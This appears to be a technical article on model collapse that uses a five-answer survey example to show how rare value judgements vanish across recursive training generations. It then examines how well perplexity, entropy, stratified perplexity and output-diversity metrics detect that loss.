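# Measuring diversity loss and the survival of rare content across successive AI model generations

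## What is lost when models learn from earlier models' output?

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when successive generations of AI models learn from the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first, while common content can look much as it did before. A chain of models may therefore lose an unusual opinion, or the reasons a minority gives for it, well before its ordinary output reads any worse. Researchers have several families of metrics for detecting these losses, and these metrics differ greatly in their sensitivity to content that was already rare.

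A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the product of these probabilities along a passage is the probability of the whole passage. Training sets the probabilities from samples. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version of this, in which the probability of a token in a given context after training equals the fraction of training examples with that context in which the token came next. Real neural networks are less transparent because what they learn in one context affects the others, but they too are trained on only a finite sample of what people write.

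The word "generation" has two senses. In experiments, it usually means a step in a recursive training chain, in which model 0 learns from human text, model 1 learns from model 0's output, and so on. In commerce, it means a released version in a product line, as GPT-4 followed GPT-3. The two can overlap, since text written by released models ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for their next release. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, point out that developers share the web as a source, so a model may also learn from the output of models that are not its ancestors. A new release usually also differs from the last in its architecture and human data, so results about chain steps don't necessarily apply to products.

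### Early and late collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of model collapse, a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set and the resulting model misrepresents reality. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, where rare content lies. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

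They name three sources of error, which compound from one generation to the next:

- Finite sampling. A sample of limited size can miss rare content altogether. This is the primary source, and it disappears only as the sample grows towards infinity.
- Limited model capacity. Some models cannot represent the true distribution however much data they get. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will put probability in the valley between them, where there was little.
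- Imperfect training. The learning procedure itself has biases, for instance in the objective it optimises, and these would remain with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Some researchers define collapse more narrowly. Seddik and colleagues study "total collapse", in which a single token ends up with all the probability. Other theorists count only errors that grow without limit over infinitely many generations. A chain of models can avoid both kinds of collapse and still lose most of its rare content, so the meaning of a proof that collapse "does not occur" depends on the definition it uses.

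What the next model trains on matters just as much, and there are three basic regimes. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under accumulation, new output joins a growing pool that keeps all the old data. In the third regime, each round adds fresh human data alongside the synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues describe many of these cases with one formula, in which a fraction α of the next dataset comes from the new model, β from the data that the previous generation used and γ from the original human data, with α + β + γ = 1. Replacement is the case α = 1. Seddik and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice and treat it as the worst case, but its loss is the easiest to compute.

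### Five answers to a moral question

Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The five answers range from "never" to "always", and 2, 8, 30, 45 and 15 per cent of people choose them, in that order. The 2 per cent who answer "never" hold the rare value judgement in this example. A rare value judgement is a considered moral or political judgement, or a reason or exception attached to one, that few people express.

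Suppose model 0 reproduces these shares perfectly and writes n = 100 answers, and model 1 adopts the shares in those answers. Each answer has a 0.98 probability of being something other than "never", so the probability that "never" doesn't appear at all is 0.98^100, or 13 per cent. In general, an answer with share p disappears in one step with probability (1 − p)^n. For the 8 per cent answer, that is about 1 in 4,000.

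"Never" may survive the first step with only one copy instead of the expected two. Its chance of vanishing in the next step is then 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. Under replacement, an answer whose share falls to zero cannot return, because a model that gives it no probability never produces it, and no later model in the chain is trained on it.

Biologists worked out this process long before language models existed. It is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is when each generation is a random sample of the last. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, extended the theory to chains of learners, each of which estimates a model from its teacher's samples and passes samples on to its own student. They compared it to the children's game of Telephone. The theory also gives the time to loss. Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation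 of a Mutant Gene*, treated the changing share as a continuous random motion, known as a diffusion approximation. In the version for n single copies, the average time to loss, among the chains that do lose the answer, is

−2n × p/(1 − p) × ln p.

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this comes to 16.0 generations. The approximation works well for such purposes. In a simulation in *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019), 10,000 populations of 128 copies took an average of 175.0 generations to become uniform, close to the 177.5 predicted by the corresponding formula.

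The distribution around this average is lopsided, however. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) bounds the chance that an answer has vanished by generation k at exp(−np·g), where g is 1 at k = 1 and each further generation replaces g with 1 − e^(−g). At k = 5, g is 0.312 and the bound is 54 per cent. The bound is close to the true value for small shares, so about half of all chains have lost "never" by the fifth generation, while a few keep it much longer and raise the mean to 16.

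A common measure of diversity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the model differ. For the human shares it is 1 − (0.0004 + 0.0064 + 0.09 + 0.2025 + 0.0225) = 0.678. Two draws from the next model trace back to the same training example with probability 1/n, in which case they agree. Otherwise they behave like two independent draws from the previous model. Seddik and colleagues prove that the index is therefore multiplied, on average, by (1 − 1/n) at each step. With n = 100, its average after 16 steps is 0.99^16, or 85 per cent, of its starting value.

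| Generation in the chain | Chance that "never" has vanished | Average index, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 99% |
| 5 | about 54% | 95% |
| 10 | about 71% | 90% |
| 16 | about 80% | 85% |

The index responds slowly because squaring gives rare answers almost no weight. If "never" disappears and its 2 per cent is shared among the other answers in proportion, the index falls from 0.678 to 0.665. That is a fall of under 2 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

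Averaging over many chains does not reveal the loss either. Resampling does not favour any answer, so the expected share of "never" stays at 2 per cent in every generation. But by generation 16 the actual share is zero in about four chains out of five and averages roughly 10 per cent in the rest. Likewise, if many questions each have their own 2 per cent answer, the pooled share of rare answers could hold steady even after most of those answers had disappeared.

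Late collapse takes much longer. A bound from Seddik and colleagues implies that this chain takes more than 80 generations on average to reach a single answer. Each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so the most popular answer has a 45 per cent chance and "never" has a 2 per cent chance.

### How large is the sample, really?

These calculations all used n = 100, but real training sets are vastly bigger. Suresh and colleagues note that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original data, so forgetting relatively frequent words "may take a very large number" of rounds. If "never" keeps its 2 per cent share but appears 2,000 times among 100,000 answers, their formula implies that half the chains would take more than 5,000 generations to lose it, which is more generations than any product line will reach.

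I think the objection succeeds for common opinions and is much weaker for rare judgements.

 

How quickly content is lost depends on the number of examples that bear on the same question. Seddik and colleagues observe that when there are many contexts, each has fairly few samples, and content within a given context is lost quickly. A common view on lying may occur millions of times in a web corpus, while a particular exception to it, with its reason, may occur a handful of times. However, their model treats every context as unrelated to every other, which real networks don't. A network might therefore preserve a rare judgement by analogy with similar ones, or it might overwrite it with the majority pattern, and we can't tell which from the resampling argument.

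*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step. With a fixed sample size, diversity vanishes in the long run. To prevent this, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If it doubles every generation, the squared error in estimating an average levels off at twice what a single round of human data would give.

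Much of the theory concerns bell curves instead of lists of answers, because a mean and a variance describe a bell curve completely. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates two mechanisms in bell curves: the estimated mean drifts, and the estimated variance contracts. The two contribute equally to the total loss of information. When a model has to estimate the variance from data, as practical models do, it degrades twice as fast as when the variance is known. The paper calls contraction a "silent killer" because it happens without an obvious shift in the distribution. On the five-answer scale, drift would move the average answer towards "never" or "always", and contraction would bunch the answers around their average. The analogy has limits for rare answers, because bell-curve approximations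 miss behaviour in the tail that exact counts capture, according to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026).

### Does human data prevent collapse?

When each generation's data replaces the last and the sample size stays fixed, theorists agree that collapse eventually occurs, and the ICML paper proves that no estimation method can fundamentally improve on the rate of loss. Xu and colleagues show that samples that grow fast enough can prevent collapse. Otherwise, the remedy has to come from outside the chain. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, finds two kinds of long-run behaviour, depending on whether an outside source also contributes samples, even if its contribution is minor.

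Suppose that, in the example, 10 of the 100 training answers in every round come from new human respondents. The probability that at least one of the 10 says "never" is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent, so even after the model has dropped that answer, it returns to the training data about once every five or six generations. The loss is therefore no longer permanent, though any single generation may well lack the answer.

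Accumulation, by contrast, keeps earlier answers in the pool. If the original 100 answers contained "never" twice, those two copies are still there after nine more rounds, when the pool holds 1,000 answers, so the share of "never" cannot be below 0.2 per cent. That share can still fall to a tenth of what it was, and a developer who can train on only part of the pool may miss "never" again. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) studied accumulation with a fixed amount of training data per generation and found gradual degradation instead of an explosion.

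*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) gives the most optimistic result. It assumes that every round adds fresh human data and fresh synthetic data, and that each model trains on everything accumulated so far. Under fairly mild conditions, it proves that the models converge to the true distribution. The guaranteed speed depends on whichever is smaller, the rate at which the learner would improve on clean data or the fraction of human data in each round. This guarantee can be weak. If one tenth of each round's data is human, the bound on the error shrinks no faster than the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so halving it takes at least 1,024 times as many rounds.

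A second problem seems more serious for rare judgements. Wang and colleagues show that if the incoming human data are biased in a fixed way, the models converge to the biased distribution. If people who answer "never" rarely post online, a steady supply of web text would lead successive models to reflect a population without them.

Other results set stricter conditions. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially without enough real data. Seddik and colleagues calculate that synthetic data must be exponentially scarcer than real data to guarantee that later models stay close to the first one. The ICML paper proves that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run, and that under the bell-curve model a constant share always does better for the same total. *Recursive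 Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that weighting real and synthetic data separately works better than pooling them.

Experimental results are as divided as the theory. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on mixed data, in which a small proportion of synthetic data did significant damage in some cases, while researchers avoided collapse completely in others. The results differ partly because researchers used different training regimes and measured different things. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's architecture as a further cause. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated Wikipedia-style text. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, there was only minor degradation in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts human text. This result is reassuring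 about typical text but doesn't establish that the rare content survived.

### Cutting off unlikely output

The models discussed so far sample from their full distributions. In practice, developers often suppress unlikely output because it contains many of the errors, but doing so speeds up the loss considerably. A common method is top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level and discards the rest.

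If that level is 0.95, the sampler keeps the four most popular answers, which add up to 98 per cent, and "never" is certain to disappear in one step, compared with a 13 per cent chance without the cut-off. At 0.9, the sampler keeps only the top three answers and drops both the 2 per cent and the 8 per cent answer, yet the diversity index is still 0.611, or 90 per cent of its original value. A larger sample does not help, because "never" cannot appear among the filtered answers, however many are drawn. The cut-off also makes later drift more likely to eliminate answers. At a level of 0.95, the least common remaining answer disappears as soon as its share falls to 5 per cent, whereas an unfiltered sample of 100 answers would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of missing it at that share.

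Lowering the sampling temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities, which has a milder effect of the same kind. A temperature of 0.5 squares the shares and rescales them, which reduces "never" from 2 per cent to 0.12 per cent. A sample of 100 then misses it 88 per cent of the time.

These calculations are exact only when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Samplers filter token by token, so a judgement that takes a paragraph can survive in one wording and not in another. The effect still makes experiments harder to interpret. Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their results reflect both finite sampling and a deliberate preference for likely text. The example texts in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) were sampled with top-p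 at 0.9.

### What a metric can measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text that developers kept out of training. It can miss the loss of a rare answer such as "never" in the example, because 98 per cent of the human answers are something else. In the experiments of *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems*, standard validation scores stayed stable at first while the model's entropy, the average uncertainty of its predictions, was already falling.

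Another option is to measure only the variety of the output, as the diversity index does. This requires no human data, but output can stay just as varied while becoming less faithful to the original distribution. When Seddik and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of synthetic data into a fixed amount of real data, the sum of squared shares stayed roughly constant while the distribution moved further and further from the first model's.

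Comparing the output with a human sample detects that kind of movement. Some metrics estimate how much of the range of human answers the model still produces, and others compute a distance between two distributions of opinion. For the five answers, the simplest distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Deleting "never" and rescaling the rest gives a distance of 0.02, the same as the share that disappeared, so losing a rare answer again produces a small number.

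Finally, a metric can count named categories and check directly whether an answer such as "never" still occurs. Only this approach gives an answer that occurs 2 per cent of the time as much weight as one that occurs 45 per cent of the time. It needs enough samples to distinguish an absent answer from a rare one, and somebody must have listed the answer while people were still giving it.

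## Does perplexity on human text reveal the loss?

Perplexity costs less than any of the other metrics, because developers compute it anyway during training. They take human text that the model has not trained on, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the surprise. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability. A token that the model was certain of adds 0, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The average over N tokens is the cross-entropy,

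L = −(1/N) × Σ ln q,

where q is the model's probability for each token in turn. Perplexity is e^L.

When the true shares p are known, as in the survey about lying, cross-entropy is −Σ p ln q, summed over the five answers. A model that reproduces the human shares exactly has a cross-entropy of 1.285 nats and a perplexity of 3.62. Under the usual reading, given in *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing uniformly among 3.62 options. No model can score lower on this survey, because people's answers differ and cross-entropy equals the entropy of those answers plus a penalty for every departure from the human shares.

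Nobody knows that floor for real text, so a perplexity of 20 doesn't show how much of the surprise comes from human variety and how much from the model's errors. Only changes in perplexity are informative, and *Mind the Gaps* adds that values are comparable only when the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the vocabulary and the subject matter stay the same. Recursive training chains usually meet that condition, but successive models in a product line often don't. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem of differing tokenizers.

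### Why the average hides the tail

Suppose a later generation gives "never" 1 per cent instead of 2, and the neighbouring answer gains the difference, rising from 8 to 9 per cent. Each person who answers "never" now adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, more than before. Each person who gives the neighbouring answer adds 0.118 nats less. The average loss rises by

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.08 × 0.118 = 0.0044 nats,

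which takes perplexity from 3.616 to 3.632, an increase of about 0.44 per cent. The model has lost half of its tail. An evaluator who scored both models on the same held-out answers would need about 2,200 of them before the rise reached two standard errors.

Much less interesting changes have the same effect. If the model moves four percentage points of probability from the 30 per cent answer to the 45 per cent answer and leaves the probability of "never" unchanged, the loss rises by 0.0046 nats, so perplexity doesn't distinguish the two cases.

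Ordinary prose dilutes the signal further. In a test set of a million tokens, a thousand might belong to passages that defend some rare judgement. If the model's loss on those passages rises by one nat per token, making each token 2.7 times less probable, overall perplexity rises by 0.1 per cent.

In theory, perplexity detects complete extinction perfectly, because it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that people say. In practice, a language model almost never assigns exactly zero, because it turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive. Software also commonly limits how low the logarithm can go. If the probability of "never" fell to one in a million and its neighbour gained the rest, perplexity would end up only 20 per cent above its starting value. Evaluators also compute perplexity from the model's unfiltered probabilities,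 so a top-p cut-off that removes "never" from everything the model writes leaves the model's perplexity at 3.62.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result about averaging. They show that for a wide class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if a model confidently copies one sufficiently long string of zeros and ones, there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. They tested this with a run of zeros and the same run ending in a one, on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities converged, while the chance of correctly copying the final digit of the string ending in a one collapsed. By analogy, a model could get a rare exception at the end of an otherwise conventional moral argument wrong with little effect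 on perplexity, though they did not test this.

They also show that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 99 per cent confident has a perplexity of 1.60. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time and always 85 per cent confident has a better score, 1.53. Recursive training tends to make models more confident, so perplexity can fall as long as the extra confidence is mostly justified, as it often is on common text, and rise steeply once it isn't.

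In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) directly measured how badly neural language models fit the tail. The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so they trained a GPT-2 model on web text and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They sampled a million sentences from it, trained new models on them, and compared the new models' probabilities with the original model's on 500,000 further sentences. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences from the original model, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. The missing probability went to ill-formed sentences rather than common ones. More training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

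This experiment amounts to one step of a recursive chain under replacement, so the tail was already thinning at the first step. The experiment also shows why the test data must be held out. One of the models recovered the true probabilities of training sentences almost perfectly, however rare the sentence was, so an evaluator who looked only at those sentences would have found nothing wrong.

Some definitions of collapse depend only on average loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists one that counts any rise in population risk as collapse. Population risk is the expected loss on real data, which held-out perplexity roughly estimates. A chain of models can lose much of its rare content while this average barely changes.

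### Which model, and whose text?

Papers on model collapse use "perplexity" for several different measurements. The one described so far uses the probabilities the new model assigns to human text. It rises when the model gives too little probability to things people say, so in principle it detects missing content, though perhaps only faintly.

The reverse measurement uses an earlier model, usually one trained on human text, to calculate the perplexity of the new model's output. It detects output that the earlier model would have been unlikely to produce, but not answers that have gone missing. If a later generation drops "never" and rescales the other answers, the perplexity of its output under the original shares falls from 3.62 to 3.43, which looks like an improvement. A model that gives the 45 per cent answer every time gets the lowest possible perplexity, 2.22.

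Shumailov and colleagues used both measurements in their 2024 experiment, which is still the standard reference even though its model was tiny compared with current ones. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and its perplexity on held-out articles fell from 115 to 34. For each later generation, the current model wrote a 64-token continuation of every block in the original training set, and they trained the next model on those continuations. They ran each chain of generations five times.

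The paper describes the loss when no original data was kept as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a loss of between 20 and 28 points. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia far better than the untuned model had. Yet in the published example, the ninth generation answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Perplexity probably stayed low because every continuation started from real text and every later generation started from a model already fine-tuned on real articles.

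When they scored the output with the first model, they found that more and more of the generated sequences had low perplexity, so the chain was concentrating on sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. A long tail of very high perplexities also appeared, made up of sequences that the first model would never have produced. These changes push the average in opposite directions, so only the full histogram shows both. Because many outputs repeated themselves, the researchers also ran chains with a penalty on repetition. The penalty doubled perplexity, and the models were at least as prone to collapse as without it.

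A further variant measures perplexity on the model's own training text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies it had generated. Over five rounds, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, while their index of how differently the model recognised men's and women's professions worsened from 13.18 to 19.38. They conclude that bias can grow while language modelling improves. However, they computed perplexity on each round's own training data, which was human in round 0 and partly synthetic afterwards. The fall shows that the biographies became easier to predict, but not how well the model still predicted human ones. The damage did show up in another standard metric, as the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 42 to 32 per cent over the same rounds.

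In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) define surplexity as the perplexity of a single document under the model that is about to train on it. Under Meta's Llama 2, one of their Wikipedia documents had a surplexity of 1.6 and a scientific abstract had 44.5, so the typical token had a probability of about 62 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second. They hypothesise that models collapse when they train on text with low surplexity, whether people or models wrote it. They therefore select the documents with the highest surplexity for the next round of training, and report that this works at least as well as adding human data, with no need to know which documents people wrote.

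The idea is attractive for rare judgements because the filter would favour those that resampling tends to lose. In the survey, "never" has a surplexity of 50, compared with 2.2 for the most popular answer. But garbled text is surprising too, and the histograms from Shumailov and colleagues suggest that late generations produce a lot of it. The filter also can't select a judgement that has already disappeared from the pool. *ForTIFAI* (2025) applies a related idea to single tokens, with a loss function that ignores those the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

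### Silent collapse

Zhang (2026) argues in *Silent Collapse* that chains of recursively trained models pass through a phase in which their predictions narrow while perplexity on validation text stays level or improves. Zhang's early signal of this narrowing is the entropy of the next-token predictions on a fixed set of prompts, which, unlike perplexity, doesn't depend on which token a person wrote.

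The main experiment used a small transformer and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its "real" data are not human text. Zhang ran five chains with different random seeds and defined two alarms. The entropy alarm triggers when entropy falls below half its starting value, and the perplexity alarm triggers when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value so far and never comes back down. The median chain triggered the entropy alarm at generation 4 and the perplexity alarm at generation 6.

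Zhang reports that entropy gave the earlier warning in all five chains, but the published quartiles don't quite fit that count. They are generations 4 and 6 for the entropy alarm and 6 and 6 for the perplexity alarm, which with only five chains implies that entropy gave no earlier warning in at least one. The entropy rule was also flexible, since Zhang used a second signal, the change in the model's internal representations, when entropy was ambiguous. The perplexity alarm can only be identified in hindsight, because nobody can know at generation 6 that perplexity will never recover.

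Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on WikiText-2. Here, figures are available for each generation of both an unregulated chain and one with 10 per cent real data.

| Generation | Unregulated: entropy | Unregulated: perplexity | 10% real data: entropy | 10% real data: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
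| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The first three rows of the unregulated chain support the central claim, because entropy fell by 24 per cent while perplexity improved by a quarter. Anyone tracking only perplexity would have concluded that generation 2 was better.

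The alarm rule does much worse. Under Zhang's rules, the entropy alarm goes off when entropy falls below 1.74, half its starting value, which first happens in the unregulated chain at generation 4. The perplexity alarm goes off three generations later, at generation 7, but that gap depends on comparing a halving of entropy with a fivefold increase in perplexity. Perplexity had already more than doubled from its minimum of 23.0 by generation 4, so an alarm set at a doubling would have gone off then too.

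The halving rule also flags the chain with 10 per cent real data at generation 2, though that chain never collapsed and finished with a slightly better perplexity than it started with. A more sensitive threshold doesn't help, because a threshold of a 20 per cent fall in entropy would flag the unregulated chain at generation 2 but the stable chain at generation 1.

Judged by perplexity, that was a false alarm. But the stable chain ended with about the same perplexity as generation 0 and only 64 per cent of generation 0's entropy, the kind of mismatch Zhang warns about. Neither number shows whether the chain's rare content survived.

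The mixing schedule offers a more ordinary explanation of the silent phase. Zhang planned to raise the synthetic share from 25 per cent in generation 1 to 100 per cent in generation 4. The average share reported for the unregulated TinyStories chains, 0.893, exactly matches this schedule over 14 generations. Those chains were therefore probably still training on some real data during the silent phase, and the median entropy alarm came in the first generation trained without it. If the GPT-2 chain followed the same schedule, which Zhang doesn't state, its early improvement could simply be adaptation to Wikipedia. Its starting perplexity of 30.9 fits this reading, since *Dreams are more “predictable” than you think*, which compares dream reports with Wikipedia articles, puts GPT-2 without fine-tuning at roughly 27 to 32 on the same benchmark.

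Wang and colleagues got a different result from a similar experiment, in which they fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on a larger Wikipedia collection. Without real data, held-out perplexity worsened steadily as entropy and the variety of word sequences fell, and they report no silent phase. With 10 per cent real data in every round, perplexity kept improving and entropy stayed close to its level in the all-real run, whereas entropy halved in Zhang's chain. Wang and colleagues used new real passages in each round, which may explain some of the difference. Entropy can fall while perplexity improves, but this doesn't happen in every run of recursive training.

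### Could the damage be repaired?

Zhang also tested whether early detection would have made repair easier. Zhang took the models at generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories chain and trained each further on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table gives the perplexity each model reached.

| Starting point | 0.5% real data, 400 steps | 2% real data, 800 steps | 10% real data, 1,600 steps |
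|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the weakest treatment, the late models recovered much less well than the early ones, and Zhang concludes that recoverability declines as collapse proceeds. But generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 under all three treatments, and generation 2 did worst of all under the strongest one. With a single chain, we can't tell whether that reversal is noise. None of the treated models came near the perplexity of about 12 that chains with less synthetic data kept throughout, so limiting synthetic data from the start worked far better than treating models after collapse. The test measures recovery only by average perplexity, so it doesn't show whether rare content was recovered.

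Zhang's proposed method for preventing collapse automatically reduces the share of synthetic data as entropy falls. It held perplexity at 11.9, while the unregulated chains ended in the hundreds of millions. Much simpler controls also kept perplexity low. A randomly shuffled version of the same schedule reached 11.6, and a constant synthetic share of 27 per cent, equal to the average under regulation, reached 10.9. The benefit apparently came mostly from using less synthetic data, rather than from monitoring entropy. Zhang fairly replies that nobody would know the right constant share in advance, but a constant share of 50 per cent also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 13.7.

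### Perplexity by stratum

A more direct remedy is to stop averaging over everything. Evaluators can sort the held-out human data into strata, for instance common and rare judgements, and report perplexity for each. The overall figure is then a weighted geometric mean of the separate ones, with each stratum's share of the data as its weight, so a rare stratum has almost no influence on it. In the survey, with "never" as the rare stratum, the figures are:

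| Change in the model | All answers | Common answers | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.616 | 3.427 | 50 |
| "Never" falls to 1%, neighbour rises to 9% | 3.632 | 3.395 | 100 |
| "Never" falls to 0.1%, neighbour rises to 9.9% | 3.774 | 3.368 | 1,000 |
| 30% answer falls to 26%, 45% answer rises to 49% | 3.633 | 3.443 | 50 |

The halving that changed overall perplexity by 0.44 per cent doubles perplexity in the rare stratum and slightly lowers it in the common stratum. The harmless shift between popular answers leaves perplexity in the rare stratum unchanged. For a single answer, the factor by which perplexity rises is the inverse of tail retention, the share of its original probability that the answer has kept, so a doubled perplexity means a retention of one half.

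Theory and experiment both suggest that rare strata should show the loss first. The forgetting times of Suresh and colleagues imply that strata sorted by frequency should fail in order, starting with the rarest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare entities and other long-tail subsets deteriorates early. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic text in training data, favors tail-sensitive measures because, according to earlier work on scaling laws, collapse cuts off the tail instead of thinning everything evenly.

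Defining the strata is the hard part. LeBrun and colleagues could sort sentences by true probability only because their language was artificial. Sorting human text by the current model's probabilities makes the strata change along with the model under test. Sorting once with a frozen generation 0 keeps the strata fixed, but it classes a common opinion in unusual words as rare and a rare opinion in familiar words as common. For moral and political judgements, people have to sort by content, using a sample collected before the loss.

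Perplexity can miss the damage if the text is stratified poorly. Proskurina and colleagues computed the loss separately for men's and women's biographies within each profession. The gap between the two widened only from 0.093 to 0.106 nats over five rounds, while their index of unequal recognition rose by almost half. Gender was evidently too coarse a category, since most words in a biography have nothing to do with the association between gender and profession.

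The same dilution occurs within a passage, where the judgement may depend on only a few words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal words and calculating how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. An evaluator could compare "never acceptable" with "usually acceptable" in the same way, but would have to write a matched pair for every judgement.

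The other main limitation is sample size. A survey of 1,000 people contains about 20 who answer "never". If they give their reasons in their own words, and the change in loss varies between passages with a standard deviation of 1 nat (an assumed figure), 20 passages are enough to place a halving about three standard errors from zero, while five would place it only about one and a half away. Each additional stratum adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for each has to be stricter. The passages must also stay out of all later training data, which is hard to guarantee after publication. Finally, the method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for user-supplied text.

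## What do diversity scores of the output alone show?

An evaluator can also look for narrowing without token probabilities or sorted human text, by giving the model some prompts, collecting its answers and measuring how much they differ from one another. Such scores are called reference-free metrics because they use only the model's output. They range from counts of repeated phrases to measures of how much the answers vary in meaning. They work with any commercial service and are easy to repeat at every generation.

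Suppose 100 people answer the earlier survey about lying in whole sentences of the form "It is usually acceptable", and 2 of them write "never", 8 "rarely", 30 "sometimes", 45 "usually" and 15 "always".

### Words and phrases

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Each survey sentence contains three two-word sequences, so there are 300 in all. Only 11 of them are different: "it is", plus two for each of the five adverbs. Distinct-2 is 11/300, or 3.7 per cent. If "never" disappears and more common answers take its place, distinct-2 falls to 9/300, or 3.0 per cent.

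The loss of a 2 per cent answer causes such a large fall because distinct-n counts a phrase once, whether it occurs twice or 45 times. But the example makes the metric look more sensitive than it usually is, because a rare judgement in ordinary prose seldom needs words that appear nowhere else. If the sample also covers other moral questions, "is never" and "never acceptable" will probably occur elsewhere, and losing this judgement may not remove a single phrase.

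Self-BLEU measures the overlap between outputs. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that compares a translation with reference translations. BLEU takes the shares of the text's single words, word pairs and longer sequences that also occur in the references, and combines them in a geometric mean, with a penalty for short texts. For self-BLEU, the evaluator scores each output with all the others as references and averages the results. For example, "It is never acceptable" shares three of its four words and one of its three word pairs with "It is always acceptable". If BLEU counts only single words and word pairs, the score is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. High overlap means low diversity, so Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) subtract self-BLEU from 1 in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*.

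In the sample of 100, every answer has at least one exact copy among the others. Self-BLEU is therefore 1 and the diversity score is 0, with or without "never". The metric works better on longer texts, which rarely match word for word. But an unusual judgement in a longer text still looks unoriginal if its phrases are scattered across other outputs.

Vocabulary size is the number of different words a model uses. Longer output contains more of them, so Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare models at a fixed word budget in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for text generators. They calculate how many different words to expect in a random draw of n words from the N words that each model wrote. A word that occurs c times is absent from the draw with probability C(N − c, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected vocabulary is the sum of 1 minus this probability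 over all the different words. The same formula works for whole answers. A draw of 50 of the 100 survey answers has a 75 per cent chance of including "never", and it contains 4.75 different answers on average.

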